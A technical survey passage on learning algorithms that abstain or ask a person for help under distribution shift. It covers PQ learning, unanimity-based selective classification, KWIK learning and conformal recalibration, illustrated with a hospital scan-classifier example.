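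The theorem in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) allows for an attacker who knows both h and S. A reviewer whose comments NeurIPS published with the paper objected that an attacker who knows h should also know S, and would choose inputs from inside it. Rejectron is deterministic, so the attacker can compute the S that any batch would produce. But S depends on the batch, and an attacker who adds enough inputs to exploit a mistake gives Rejectron enough evidence to reject them.

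Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters and built two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was ordinary lowercase images. The other half of the first set was capitals. The other half of the second set was 3,000 copies of one misclassified image of each letter, each copy with a single pixel changed by at most 4 levels out of 256. They ran a one-round version of URejectron, which trains a model to separate old inputs from new and puts a threshold on its score. On both sets, some thresholds gave few rejections under P and few errors under Q.

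For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain without using the test inputs. Its error rate was 0.8% on the set with capitals but 77% on the set with repeated mistakes. The same reviewer pointed out that near-identical copies are very easy to identify, and that the experiments never ran the full algorithms. The results support the argument about repeated mistakes but do not show how well Rejectron works.

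### The price in abstentions

PQ learning puts no fixed limit on rejections under Q, which are the abstentions the hospital will actually experience. No such limit is possible, because the right response to a batch of entirely unreadable scans is to reject them all. Goldwasser and colleagues instead prove that

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q),

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. To see why the bound holds, draw an input from P and change it with probability TV(P, Q) in a way that gives it the distribution Q. If the guard rejects the result, either it would have rejected the original or the input changed.

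The bound can be useless even after a harmless shift. If a new scanner leaves a faint trace in every image, P and Q do not overlap, the distance is 1, and the bound permits abstaining on every scan. Rejectron will do so if C is flexible enough to contain a rule that fits all the training data and reverses h's answer on every new scan.

A second bound covers familiar inputs that have become more common. If no input is more than Λ times as likely under Q as under P, then rej_Q is at most Λ times rej_P. For example, if 5% of a hospital's training scans were of infants and it now scans only infants, Λ is 20, provided the distribution of infant scans has not changed. A rejection rate of 1% under P could then rise to 20% under Q.

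Kalai and Kanade, in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), count these abstentions directly. An error costs 1 and an abstention costs a fixed amount c. Their algorithm gives each new input a probability of abstaining, chosen to minimize the average cost under whichever rule consistent with the training data would make that cost highest. The calculation contains no unknown quantities. They prove that the expected cost per input is at most

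c · TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n.

With c = 0.1, a distance of 0.1, d = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound is about 0.014, equivalent to 1.4 errors per hundred scans. The first term is the loss the hospital would incur if it knew exactly which tenth of the scans had no counterpart in training and abstained on those. The second term shrinks like d/n because rejections under P no longer count. In the example of the 100 rare patterns, P and Q barely overlap, so the bound already allows for abstaining on almost every new scan.

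### Accepting or refusing a whole batch

Rejectron has to find the best-fitting rule in C for artificial data that no rule in C might fit perfectly, which can take impractically long even for simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) introduced a coarser kind of abstention that is easier to compute in some settings. The learner looks at the unlabeled batch and either refuses all of it or accepts it and returns a classifier. With high probability, any classifier it returns must have an error rate of at most ε on the new distribution, and the learner must accept if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs.

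One of their tests compares moments, which are averages of products of the input's coordinates, such as means and correlations. The learner rejects the batch if any moment up to some degree differs noticeably from its value under the training distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training answers and classifies inputs by the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training inputs also nearly agree on the new ones. Accuracy in training therefore carries over to deployment for any rule that fits closely between two such polynomials. The method is efficient for linear rules and small decision trees, among others, but only when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal one. The hospital can check its own training data for this condition,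 but medical images are unlikely to meet it.

The learner can satisfy both conditions and still refuse every batch that differs at all from the training data. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) points out that moment matching can refuse a batch over a shift much smaller than ε. Its algorithm removes outliers instead. It looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the new inputs than on the training distribution, discards the region where the polynomial is largest in absolute value, and repeats. Almost all the inputs in each discarded region are outliers, so the algorithm removes few ordinary ones. This gave the first testers that accept a batch after a shift of order ε, and the first efficient PQ learners for several of the same classes.

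Refusing whole batches is no easier in general than abstaining on single inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that any efficient batch tester can be converted into an efficient PQ learner if both must work for every training distribution. When a tester refuses a batch, it has told the batch apart from the training data. The conversion extracts from this refusal a weak rule for distinguishing single inputs, then combines many such rules to find regions made up mostly of new inputs, where the learner abstains. Batch testing without assumptions about the training distribution is therefore as hard as PQ learning, which researchers believe to be intractable even for linear rules. Linear rules become efficiently learnable if the learner may ask for the correct labels of inputs of its choice before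 it sees the new batch.

### A policy that learns when to stop

A robot's actions affect what it encounters next, so one bad decision can ruin the rest of the run. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this case. The learner gets recordings of an expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the expert's situations in a test environment, where the same actions may have different effects. The learner must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it must do nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

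The SeqRejectron algorithm trains a base policy and selects a small set of "validators", other policies that also match all the recorded actions. The robot follows the base policy until a validator would act differently. When policies are deterministic, the amount of data needed does not grow with the length of the task, except through the total cost a run can incur and the size of the policy class.

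Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version in which the expert takes over when the learner stops. They set the stopping threshold on episodes from the training environment, aiming to stop in at most 5% of them. In the table, "gap closed" is the share of the performance gap between the base policy and the expert that the handoffs recovered.

| Task | Change in the test environment | Gap closed | Episodes stopped in training environment |
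|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Careful choice of validators clearly mattered only in Pendulum, where the chosen set left 0.2% of the gap open at a 5% stopping rate and a random set of the same size left 27%. Elsewhere, random sets did about as well. The validators' ability to disagree with the base policy mattered more. In BipedalWalker, validators trained to disagree with it on the test recordings closed 51% of the gap, while near-copies of it closed 16%. When the change was a single shove at the start of an episode, the method recovered nothing, because the situations that followed resembled those in training.

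### What is still assumed

These methods make assumptions about the correct answers, though not about how the new inputs are distributed. The basic theorems require the same rule f to be correct in training and deployment. That excludes conditional shift, such as a new criterion for pneumonia, which Rejectron cannot detect because the scans stay the same.

The second assumption is realizability, which means that f belongs to C. In the earlier example, the disease left marks on the lung that did not affect the features the detector used. If every rule in C uses only those features, a healthy scan and a diseased one can have identical values for them, and then no rule in C diagnoses both correctly. The proof that errors are rare fails in that case because f is not among the candidates in step 2. The hospital can make realizability more plausible by choosing a larger class, but that requires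 more data and usually leads to more abstention.

Weaker versions of the assumption allow the best rule to make some mistakes, but even a few mistakes weaken the guarantee disproportionately. Suppose the hospital knows that some rule in C is wrong on at most a share η of cases in both training and deployment. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no learner can then guarantee that the error rate under Q and the rejection rate under P are both below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%.

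Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the sharpest known guarantee of this kind for an efficient algorithm. Take the rule in C with the lowest combined error in training and deployment, and call its two error rates λ_train and λ_test. If the learner may reject a share r of inputs from P, its error under Q is at most

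λ_test + (λ_train + the lowest training error of any rule in C) / r,

plus an amount that more data can make as small as desired. If all three error rates are 0.5% and r is 5%, the bound is 20.5%. The hospital also cannot measure λ_test from undiagnosed scans, so it has to assume that this number is small. If the criterion for pneumonia changes, it may not be.

The PQ guarantee covers future inputs only if they come from the same Q as the unlabeled batch. If the hospital chooses S using April's scans and keeps it through May, it again assumes that May's scans will resemble April's. The transductive version avoids this by covering only the batch in hand, but the hospital then has to collect the whole batch before it can rely on any of the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a late check can still be useful, because finding an unusual group of scans at the end of a week could reveal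 a new disease. But in an emergency department, doctors may already have acted on the answers by then.

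## The view that unanimity among hypotheses removes the assumption

PQ learning allows a few errors and needs a batch of new inputs, whereas older methods allow no errors and can handle each input as it arrives. In these methods, the learner keeps every hypothesis in its class that fits all the training data. It answers when they all agree on the input and abstains otherwise.

Write H for the class, f for the correct rule and V for the set of hypotheses in H that match every training answer. Researchers call V the version space. Suppose that H contains f, which is the realizability assumption, and that the training answers are correct. Then f matches every training answer, so f is in V. If every member of V gives the same answer on an input x, that answer must be f(x). The learner is therefore right whenever it answers. ∎

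The proof assumes nothing about the distribution of the inputs, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses them. The hospital needs neither a threshold nor a calibration set. Like a PQ learner, the method can accept a very unusual scan, as long as all the hypotheses in V agree on its label.

### Cut-offs on a line

Suppose a scan shows disease exactly when some measurement reaches an unknown cut-off. The hospital has healthy scans at 1, 2 and 3 and diseased scans at 7, 8 and 9. Every cut-off above 3 and up to 7 fits these data. All of these cut-offs classify a scan at 12 as diseased, although the hospital has never seen a measurement that high. They give different answers for a scan at 5, or anywhere else between 3 and 7, so the rule abstains there. If disease does follow a cut-off, every answer the rule gives is correct.

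The abstention rate does depend on the inputs. Suppose the hospital has 999 training scans and the next scan is exchangeable with them. The rule abstains on the new scan only if that scan has the highest measurement of all the healthy scans or the lowest of all the diseased ones. The probability of this is at most 2 in 1,000. If a shift brings in scans whose measurements fall mainly in the gap between the two groups, the rule may abstain on nearly all of them, but the staff will notice the abstentions.

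### How researchers developed the rule

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) studied learners that produce a program with three outputs: "yes", "no" and "I don't know". They call a learner reliable if its program is never wrong when it outputs "yes" or "no". A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this condition, so they also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program outputs "I don't know" on at most a share ε of inputs from the training distribution.

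The method starts with K candidates and keeps every one that fits the data. With (1/ε′) ln(K/δ) training examples, every remaining candidate has an error rate of at most ε′, with probability at least 1 − δ. The program abstains only where some remaining candidate is wrong, which is at most a share Kε′ of inputs. Setting ε′ = ε/K, (K/ε) ln(K/δ) examples are enough to limit abstentions to a share ε of inputs, with the same probability.

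For complicated concepts, a teacher gives one lesson on each simpler part. Rivest and Sloan's example is the tax definition of a dependent, which combines conditions on family relationship, age and income. Their program could output "I don't know" for an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died. It can also identify which part of the definition led to that answer, so the learner can request more examples of that part.

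El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, proved that no rule that is certain never to err can answer more often. Where two members of V disagree, either could be the truth, so any such rule has to abstain. They later named this extreme case perfect selective classification. For K hypotheses and m training examples, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the rule abstains on at most a share

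(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

of inputs from the training distribution. To see why, call a set of hypotheses bad if its members disagree on more than a share ε of inputs. There are at most 2ᴷ such sets. A bad set can survive as part of V only if all m training inputs miss the region where its members disagree, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. Adding up these probabilities and setting the total to δ gives the bound.

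With 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the argument of Rivest and Sloan requires about 990,000 examples, and the bound of El-Yaniv and Wiener about 70,000. An ordinary learner that always answers needs only about 990 examples to reach a 1% error rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed that, for some classes, no perfect rule can improve on their bound by more than a constant factor.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) does without a training distribution. In its KWIK setting, an adversary chooses the inputs one at a time. The learner must either answer to within ε of the truth or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct answer, possibly with noise. A run fails if any answer is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. There must also be a fixed limit on how many times the learner says "I don't know".

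If the hypothesis class H is finite and the answers contain no noise, a learner that predicts only when all remaining hypotheses agree will abstain at most |H| − 1 times. Whenever it abstains, at least two hypotheses disagree, so the correct answer eliminates at least one of them and never the true one. Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar with n regulars, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With 20 regulars there are 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 379 times and otherwise predicts correctly whether there will be a fight, even though the regulars can form more than a million different groups.

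In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) applied the unanimity rule to translating English questions into database queries. Each word contributes fixed pieces to the query, but the training data don't show which word contributes which piece. The system can still work out the query for "area of Ohio" by adding and subtracting the queries for "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". It needs to compare only two of the mappings consistent with the training data, because these mappings form a convex set once fractional counts are allowed. If any two of them disagree on a question, a suitably random pair will disagree with probability 1.

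On a standard set of questions about US geography, the system produced full queries for 59% of the test questions, about 165 in all, and made no errors on them. This result is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.8% on similar questions. The best system at the time had 91.1% precision and recall. Khani and colleagues also tested a single best-fitting mapping that abstained when its output was too far from whole numbers. For some adversarial choices of training examples, it made errors at every threshold.

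### Asking a person when hypotheses disagree

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) call this problem inductive ambiguity identification in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. They want a system to detect when its training data leave the right answer open, and to ask a person. They retell a parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network learned to judge brightness instead. A KWIK learner that considered both tank type and brightness as possible rules would ask for help with a bright picture of an American tank. If it considered only brightness, it would call the tank Soviet without asking.

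Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees of the form "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes". They judged conformal prediction insufficient because it assumes exchangeability and because a 5% error rate is too high when one error could be very harmful. KWIK learning came closer to the guarantee they wanted, but they noted that it requires realizability and that efficient algorithms existed only for simple hypothesis classes.

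Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, extended the idea to a learner that imitates a person's actions in an environment that never resets. The person may act partly at random, so the data rarely rule out any model of the person. The imitator therefore ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the total for all models ranked at or above it. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models assigns, and it asks the person with the remaining probability. For example, if one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6, takes the second with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3.

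Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t, |A| the number of actions and w the prior probability of the true model. Cohen and colleagues proved that

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| (24/w + 12) / α³,

where the sum runs over all time. The sum is finite, so the probability of asking must shrink toward zero. They also proved that the true model always stays among those the imitator keeps with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the person would.

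The bound is very loose. In a toy example, the imitator chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, with about half a million possible models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. It asked an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in 20 runs. With equal prior probabilities, the theorem's limit on the sum would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The method also reintroduces a threshold, since α should be well below w. Nobody knows w, so the designer has to estimate it, though not from a calibration set.

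### How much the rule abstains

Perfect accuracy can require complete abstention even when the hypotheses are straight lines in a plane. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the inputs on two arcs that bulge toward each other, with a different answer for each arc. However many points the learner has seen, a new point on an arc sticks out slightly beyond the straight segment between its neighbors. Some line that fits all the training data separates the new point from the training points on its arc and gives it the other arc's answer. The unanimity rule therefore abstains on every new input, even though the inputs keep the same distribution. But they proved that abstention shrinks to zero as training data accumulate when the inputs come from a mixture of normal distributions.

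An adversary who chooses the inputs can also force a learner to ask many questions. Li, Littman and Walsh consider rules that output "yes" exactly when certain of n yes-or-no conditions all hold. A learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to ask on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. With 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million questions. For cut-offs on a continuous scale, the number of questions has no limit, because the adversary can keep choosing measurements from whatever gap remains. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that intervals are also impossible to learn in this setting, which is one reason they gave the learner a batch of new inputs instead.

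### When the truth is outside the class

Now suppose that disease is present only when the measurement lies between 7 and 9, so a scan at 12 is healthy. The six training scans keep the same diagnoses, and every cut-off above 3 and up to 7 still fits them. The rule wrongly calls the scan at 12 diseased and gives no warning, because the cut-offs all agree. If the hospital requests a diagnosis only when the rule abstains, the hospital never learns the correct diagnosis for scans like this one, and the rule can repeat the error indefinitely.

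If a radiologist happened to diagnose the scan at 12, no cut-off would fit all the data. As Li, Littman and Walsh note, an empty version space proves that the true rule lies outside the class. But a finite set of diagnoses can prove that the true rule lies inside the class only if it covers every possible input. Otherwise, reversing a fitting rule's answer on one undiagnosed input gives a new rule that fits just as well, and when the class is as simple as cut-offs, the new rule is usually outside it.

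As in PQ learning, a larger class makes realizability more plausible at the price of more abstention. With the same six scans, the rule behaves as follows:

| Hypotheses considered | Calls healthy | Calls diseased | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs | 3 or below | 7 or above | Between 3 and 7 |
| Single intervals | 3 or below | 7 to 9 | Between 3 and 7, and above 9 |
| One or two intervals | Exactly 1, 2 or 3 | Exactly 7, 8 or 9 | Everywhere else |

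The hospital can prevent the error at 12 by including single intervals among its hypotheses. But if it also allows hypotheses made of two intervals, the rule gives an answer only for measurements already in the training data.

The unanimity rule replaces an assumption about which scans will arrive with one about which rules could be true. If the new assumption is false, a shift in the inputs can still cause errors. While no patient has a measurement above 9, the class of cut-offs causes no errors, even though it does not contain the true rule. Errors appear when a new group of patients has measurements around 12.

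Researchers have tried to weaken realizability. Khani and colleagues allow a fixed number of wrong training answers by keeping every mapping that disagrees with at most that many, which leads to more abstention. The true mapping must still be in the class. Wiener and El-Yaniv drop the assumption in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, but they guarantee only that their learner matches the best hypothesis in the class wherever it answers. In the example, a cut-off that matches the best cut-off still labels the scan at 12 as diseased. Taylor and colleagues report that a version of KWIK learning that handles some failures of realizability may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules.

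In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk MIRI published in 2017, Jessica Taylor argued that the real universe will not be among a learner's hypotheses, because those hypotheses have to fit inside the learner. Taylor proposed a "grain of truth" assumption instead, which requires the learner's prior to give every possible rule at least 1/k of its probability under the unknown true prior. The learner's prior can be badly weighted, but it must still give some weight to every rule that could be true.

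### Ensembles of neural networks

A large neural network can fit its training data in many ways, and for most new inputs some of these fits will probably give different answers. Requiring exact unanimity would then mean abstaining on almost every input. Engineers instead train a handful of networks, called an ensemble, and abstain when these disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite an imitation learner by Menda and colleagues (2019) that was more robust because it handed control to the demonstrator when its ensemble disagreed enough. The experiments used environments that restart, so one mistake could not spoil everything that followed.

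The proof doesn't apply to an ensemble. Khani and colleagues needed only two random mappings because the mappings consistent with their data formed a convex set, but the networks that fit a dataset generally don't form one. A few networks can agree on an input even though many others that fit the data equally well would give a different answer. If similar training leads every network in the ensemble to ignore the signs of a new disease, they will all classify the patient as healthy.

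The approximation works better when the networks differ in useful ways. In the robot-walking task of Goel, Pei and Wang, validators trained to disagree with the base policy did far better than near-copies of it. But that training required recordings from the new environment, and the stopping rule still used a threshold set in the old one.

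## The view that the detector can be recalibrated as conditions change

A hospital can recalibrate its threshold if it can collect new scans that it knows to be ordinary. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests recalibration on a detector of adversarial images, which are images altered to fool a classifier. With a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms on clean images, the detector flagged too many harmless images that had heavy noise or pixelation. Setting new thresholds on images with the same distortions brought the false-alarm rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

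Often the hospital will have less information. It may know only how its mix of patients has changed, learn the correct diagnoses one at a time, or have only undiagnosed scans. Researchers have found ways to recalibrate in each case, but each method replaces exchangeability with its own assumption.

### Reweighting the old calibration scans

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, keep the old calibration scores but count some more heavily than others. The weight of an input x is the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p is the density of inputs in calibration and q their density in deployment. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, developed p-values on this principle. For a novelty detector, *ConfHit* (2026) gives the formula as

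p = [w(x) + total weight of the calibration scans that score at least as high as x] / [w(x) + total weight of all calibration scans].

Suppose the hospital calibrated on 500 infants and 499 adults, and its patients are now 5% infants and 95% adults. An infant's scan gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and an adult's gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. A new adult scan arrives, and 13 calibration scans score at least as high, 3 from adults and 10 from infants. Both p-values also count the new scan itself. The ordinary p-value is 14/1,000, or 0.014, so a guard with α = 1% passes the scan. The weighted p-value is (4 × 1.9 + 10 × 0.1)/1,000, or 0.0086, so the guard flags it. The high-scoring infants made the scan look less unusual than it is among the hospital's current patients.

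The guarantee is exact if the ratio is exactly right. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After they resampled the test data to create a known shift, ordinary intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time and weighted intervals 90.8%.

Weighting reduces the effective amount of calibration data. By a common rule of thumb, a weighted calibration set is equivalent to (Σw)²/Σw² unweighted points, which is about 550 for the hospital's 999 scans. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) point out in *Beyond Validity* that detection depends especially on the weights of the highest-scoring calibration inputs, because these weights determine how small an anomaly's p-value can be.

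### Inputs that have no density ratio

The method requires every kind of input in deployment to have had some chance of appearing in calibration, but the hospital bought a novelty detector to catch inputs from outside the calibration data. If a new disease had no chance of appearing in calibration, p(x) is 0 for its scans and q(x)/p(x) is undefined. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states the requirement and warns that reweighting cannot correct for regions outside the calibration data.

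In practice the hospital would estimate the ratio, and an estimate can be finite even where the true ratio is undefined. Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs and used p̂/(1 − p̂) as the weight, where p̂ is the classifier's probability that the input comes from deployment. One type of classifier returned a probability of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, which made the weight infinite, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

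A large weight makes a scan harder to flag, because the scan's own weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of its p-value, which approaches 1 as the weight grows. Suppose the 999 calibration weights add up to 999, and a scan with weight W outscores all of them. Its p-value is W/(999 + W), which is at most 1% only if W is at most about 10. The guard will therefore pass any scan, however high its score, if scans of its kind seem to have become more than about ten times as common.

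This is reasonable if the ratio describes ordinary scans, because a kind of ordinary scan that has become common should not set off the detector. But a hospital that estimates the ratio from all its incoming scans treats the novel ones as ordinary. To use only ordinary scans, it would first have to remove the novel ones, which is what the detector is meant to identify. *WATCH* (2025) describes a test that can reveal an inaccurate ratio, although a conditional shift can produce the same result.

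Wang and Goel (2026) show in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* that problems can arise even when the ratio exists everywhere and the overall shift is small. Suppose one calibration scan in 100,000 shows a rare implant, and a new clinic raises the share to about 5%. The total variation distance is only 5%, but the weight of an implant scan is about 5,000. A calibration set of 999 scans probably contains no implants, and Wang and Goel show that standard methods then overestimate the ratio.

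Their remedy is to cap the weights while learning them, estimate how much weight the cap removes, and compensate with a more cautious threshold. In this example, a cap of 10 removes about 5 percentage points of weight. A hospital that tolerates 10% false alarms can aim for 5% to compensate, but if it tolerates only 1%, its guard would have to pass everything.

### Adjusting after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust a system after each success or failure, without trying to describe the shift. Their method applies to systems that return a set of possible answers, so the hospital might have its classifier list every diagnosis it cannot rule out and call a radiologist whenever the list has more than one entry.

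Let α be the target error rate and α(t) the working rate that the system uses to build its list for scan t. Let err(t) be 1 if the list omits the correct diagnosis and 0 if it contains it. After each scan the system sets

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where γ is a step size. An error lowers the working rate, which makes later lists longer, and a success raises it slightly. If α(t) falls below 0, the list contains every possible diagnosis, so the system cannot make an error and α(t) rises again. The opposite happens above 1. The working rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

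Adding up the updates over T scans gives

α(T+1) = α(1) + γ(Tα − number of errors).

Because α(T+1) cannot leave its range, the number of errors cannot stray far from Tα. Gibbs and Candès state the result as

|average error rate − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (Tγ).

Suppose α and α(1) are both 1%, γ is 0.01 and T is 10,000. The right side is (0.99 + 0.01)/100, or 1 percentage point, so the average error rate is between 0% and 2%. The upper limit on errors is in fact much tighter. Each error beyond the expected 100 lowers α(T+1) by 0.01, and α(T+1) can be at most 0.02 below α(1), so the system makes at most 102 errors in 10,000 scans, whatever scans arrive.

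The proof also makes no assumptions about the classifier, because the system can always list every label. With these settings, two errors in a row lower the working rate from 0.01 to −0.0098. It then rises by 0.0001 per scan, so the radiologist has to read about 98 scans before the rate returns to zero. Even a classifier that was wrong every time it gave a short list would meet the 1% target, because it would give one only about once in every hundred scans.

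With a reasonable predictor, the method can do much better than that. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90% for every stock, while a method with a fixed rate sometimes fell far below, for example on shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. A larger step size γ adapts faster but makes the intervals fluctuate more. The follow-up paper *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that much of the original theory assumes a fixed predictor and a fixed set of reference scores, although both should change under shift.

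### Errors that nobody can undo

A limit of 102 errors in 10,000 scans allows an error on the first scan. That may be acceptable if a doctor can correct it later, but some errors can't be undone. Suppose a robot makes independent errors on 1% of its steps, and one error in a hundred destroys something irreplaceable. Its chance of getting through 10,000 steps without such a loss is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%.

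Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, judge a learner by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Because the chances multiply, the total extra risk over the whole run has to approach zero as runs get longer, not just the average extra risk per step (*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, 2025).

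Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that can be learned online when mistakes are harmless, their algorithm asks less and less often while its extra risk approaches zero. As with the unanimity rule, this protection depends on an assumption about which rules could be correct.

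### Feedback on only some cases

Adaptive conformal inference also needs the correct answer after every step, and abstention can prevent the system from getting it. When a robot stops and hands control to a simpler program, nobody finds out whether the robot's own next move would have been safe. A guard that is too strict about some kind of situation may therefore never get the evidence needed to correct it. In the hospital, the missing answers are instead for the scans that the guard passes, because nobody diagnoses them.

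*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) considers a learner that receives the correct answer only when its prediction set contains that answer. Earlier methods for such partial feedback assumed i.i.d. data, and the paper extends them to data that an adversary may choose.

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) handles feedback that arrives at random by dividing the step size by the probability of receiving feedback. If people check one case in ten, each checked case moves the threshold ten times as far. The long-run average then still approaches the target, provided every case has some chance of being checked. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that had learned to wipe away a line with straight strokes. When the human expert switched to a zigzag, the robot's uncertainty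 rose and it asked for help more often than a robot that relied on disagreement within an ensemble. They acknowledge that the guarantee concerns the long run, while real robots run for a limited time.

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, use random checks to guarantee the detection rate, which calibration on ordinary inputs cannot do. People label every input that the detector flags and, in the experiments, a random 20% of those it passes. Each novel input found among the passed ones counts five times, to represent those that nobody checked. The method estimates the share of novel inputs that each threshold would miss and adds a margin for sampling error. It then picks the threshold that flags the fewest inputs while missing at most 5% of novel ones.

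At first no threshold qualifies, so people have to label every input. In simulations this lasted for about 1,770 inputs when 20% were novel and about 14,170 when 2.5% were, or roughly 350 novel inputs in both cases. A hospital in the same position would have to see about 350 cases of a new disease before its detector could clear any scan without a person reading it.

The guarantee also holds only if future novel inputs resemble those that people have already labeled. If another new disease appears, the old estimate of the miss rate no longer applies. Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest using only recent labels and, once these reveal a change, sending every input to people again. This shortens the period of excess misses but cannot remove it, because the method cannot respond until some of the new cases have been found. Its successor, *ASAT* (2025), adapts the score as well as the threshold,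 but its guarantee still holds only between changes.

### Recalibrating without labels

Labels for recalibration are expensive and often unavailable. Balachandran measured how a threshold performs without recalibration in 96 combinations of models and datasets covering images, text and documents. Thresholds set on training data for a 10% false alarm rate gave 19.4% on average, while thresholds set on ordinary inputs held back from the test data gave 10.0%. Shifting the old data to the new average did not help, because the main change was in how widely the features varied.

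Balachandran's correction sets the threshold on the unlabeled stream itself, which may contain novel inputs:

1. Compute a p-value for each input in a recent window, using the old calibration scores. Without drift, half of the ordinary inputs should have p-values above 0.5, while novel inputs should mostly have small ones. Estimate the novel share as 1 − (number of p-values above 0.5)/(n/2), where n is the size of the window, and add a margin for sampling error. Call the result π̂.
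2. Set the threshold so that it flags a share α(1 − π̂) − ε of the window, where ε is another margin for sampling error.
3. Apply the threshold to the next batch, then update the window and repeat.

This controls false alarms as long as π̂ is at least π, the true share of novel inputs. Apart from sampling error, the threshold flags at most a share α(1 − π̂) of all inputs. Even if every flagged input were ordinary, the false-alarm rate would be at most α(1 − π̂)/(1 − π), which is then no more than α.

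Suppose the window holds 10,000 scans and 4,600 of them have p-values above 0.5. The estimated novel share is 8%, and adding the margin for 95% confidence gives a π̂ of 10.7%. At α = 10%, the method flags the top 7.6% of scans. At the hospital's target of 1%, it flags nothing, because the margin ε is larger than α(1 − π̂). The window would have to grow to about 23,000 scans, or more than three weeks' work at 1,000 scans a day, before the method could flag any. But the method assumes that scans throughout the window and in the next batch come from the same mixture.

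The estimate π̂ also depends on drift pushing it up at least as much as novel scans that look ordinary push it down. Drift pushes it up when it raises the scores of ordinary scans, which makes some of them look novel. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a new disease. Without drift, about 475 of the 950 ordinary scans would have p-values above 0.5. If drift reduces that number to 440, the condition holds as long as no more than 35 of the 50 novel scans have p-values above 0.5. The hospital cannot test this condition because, as the two-world argument shows, undiagnosed scans cannot settle whether it holds.

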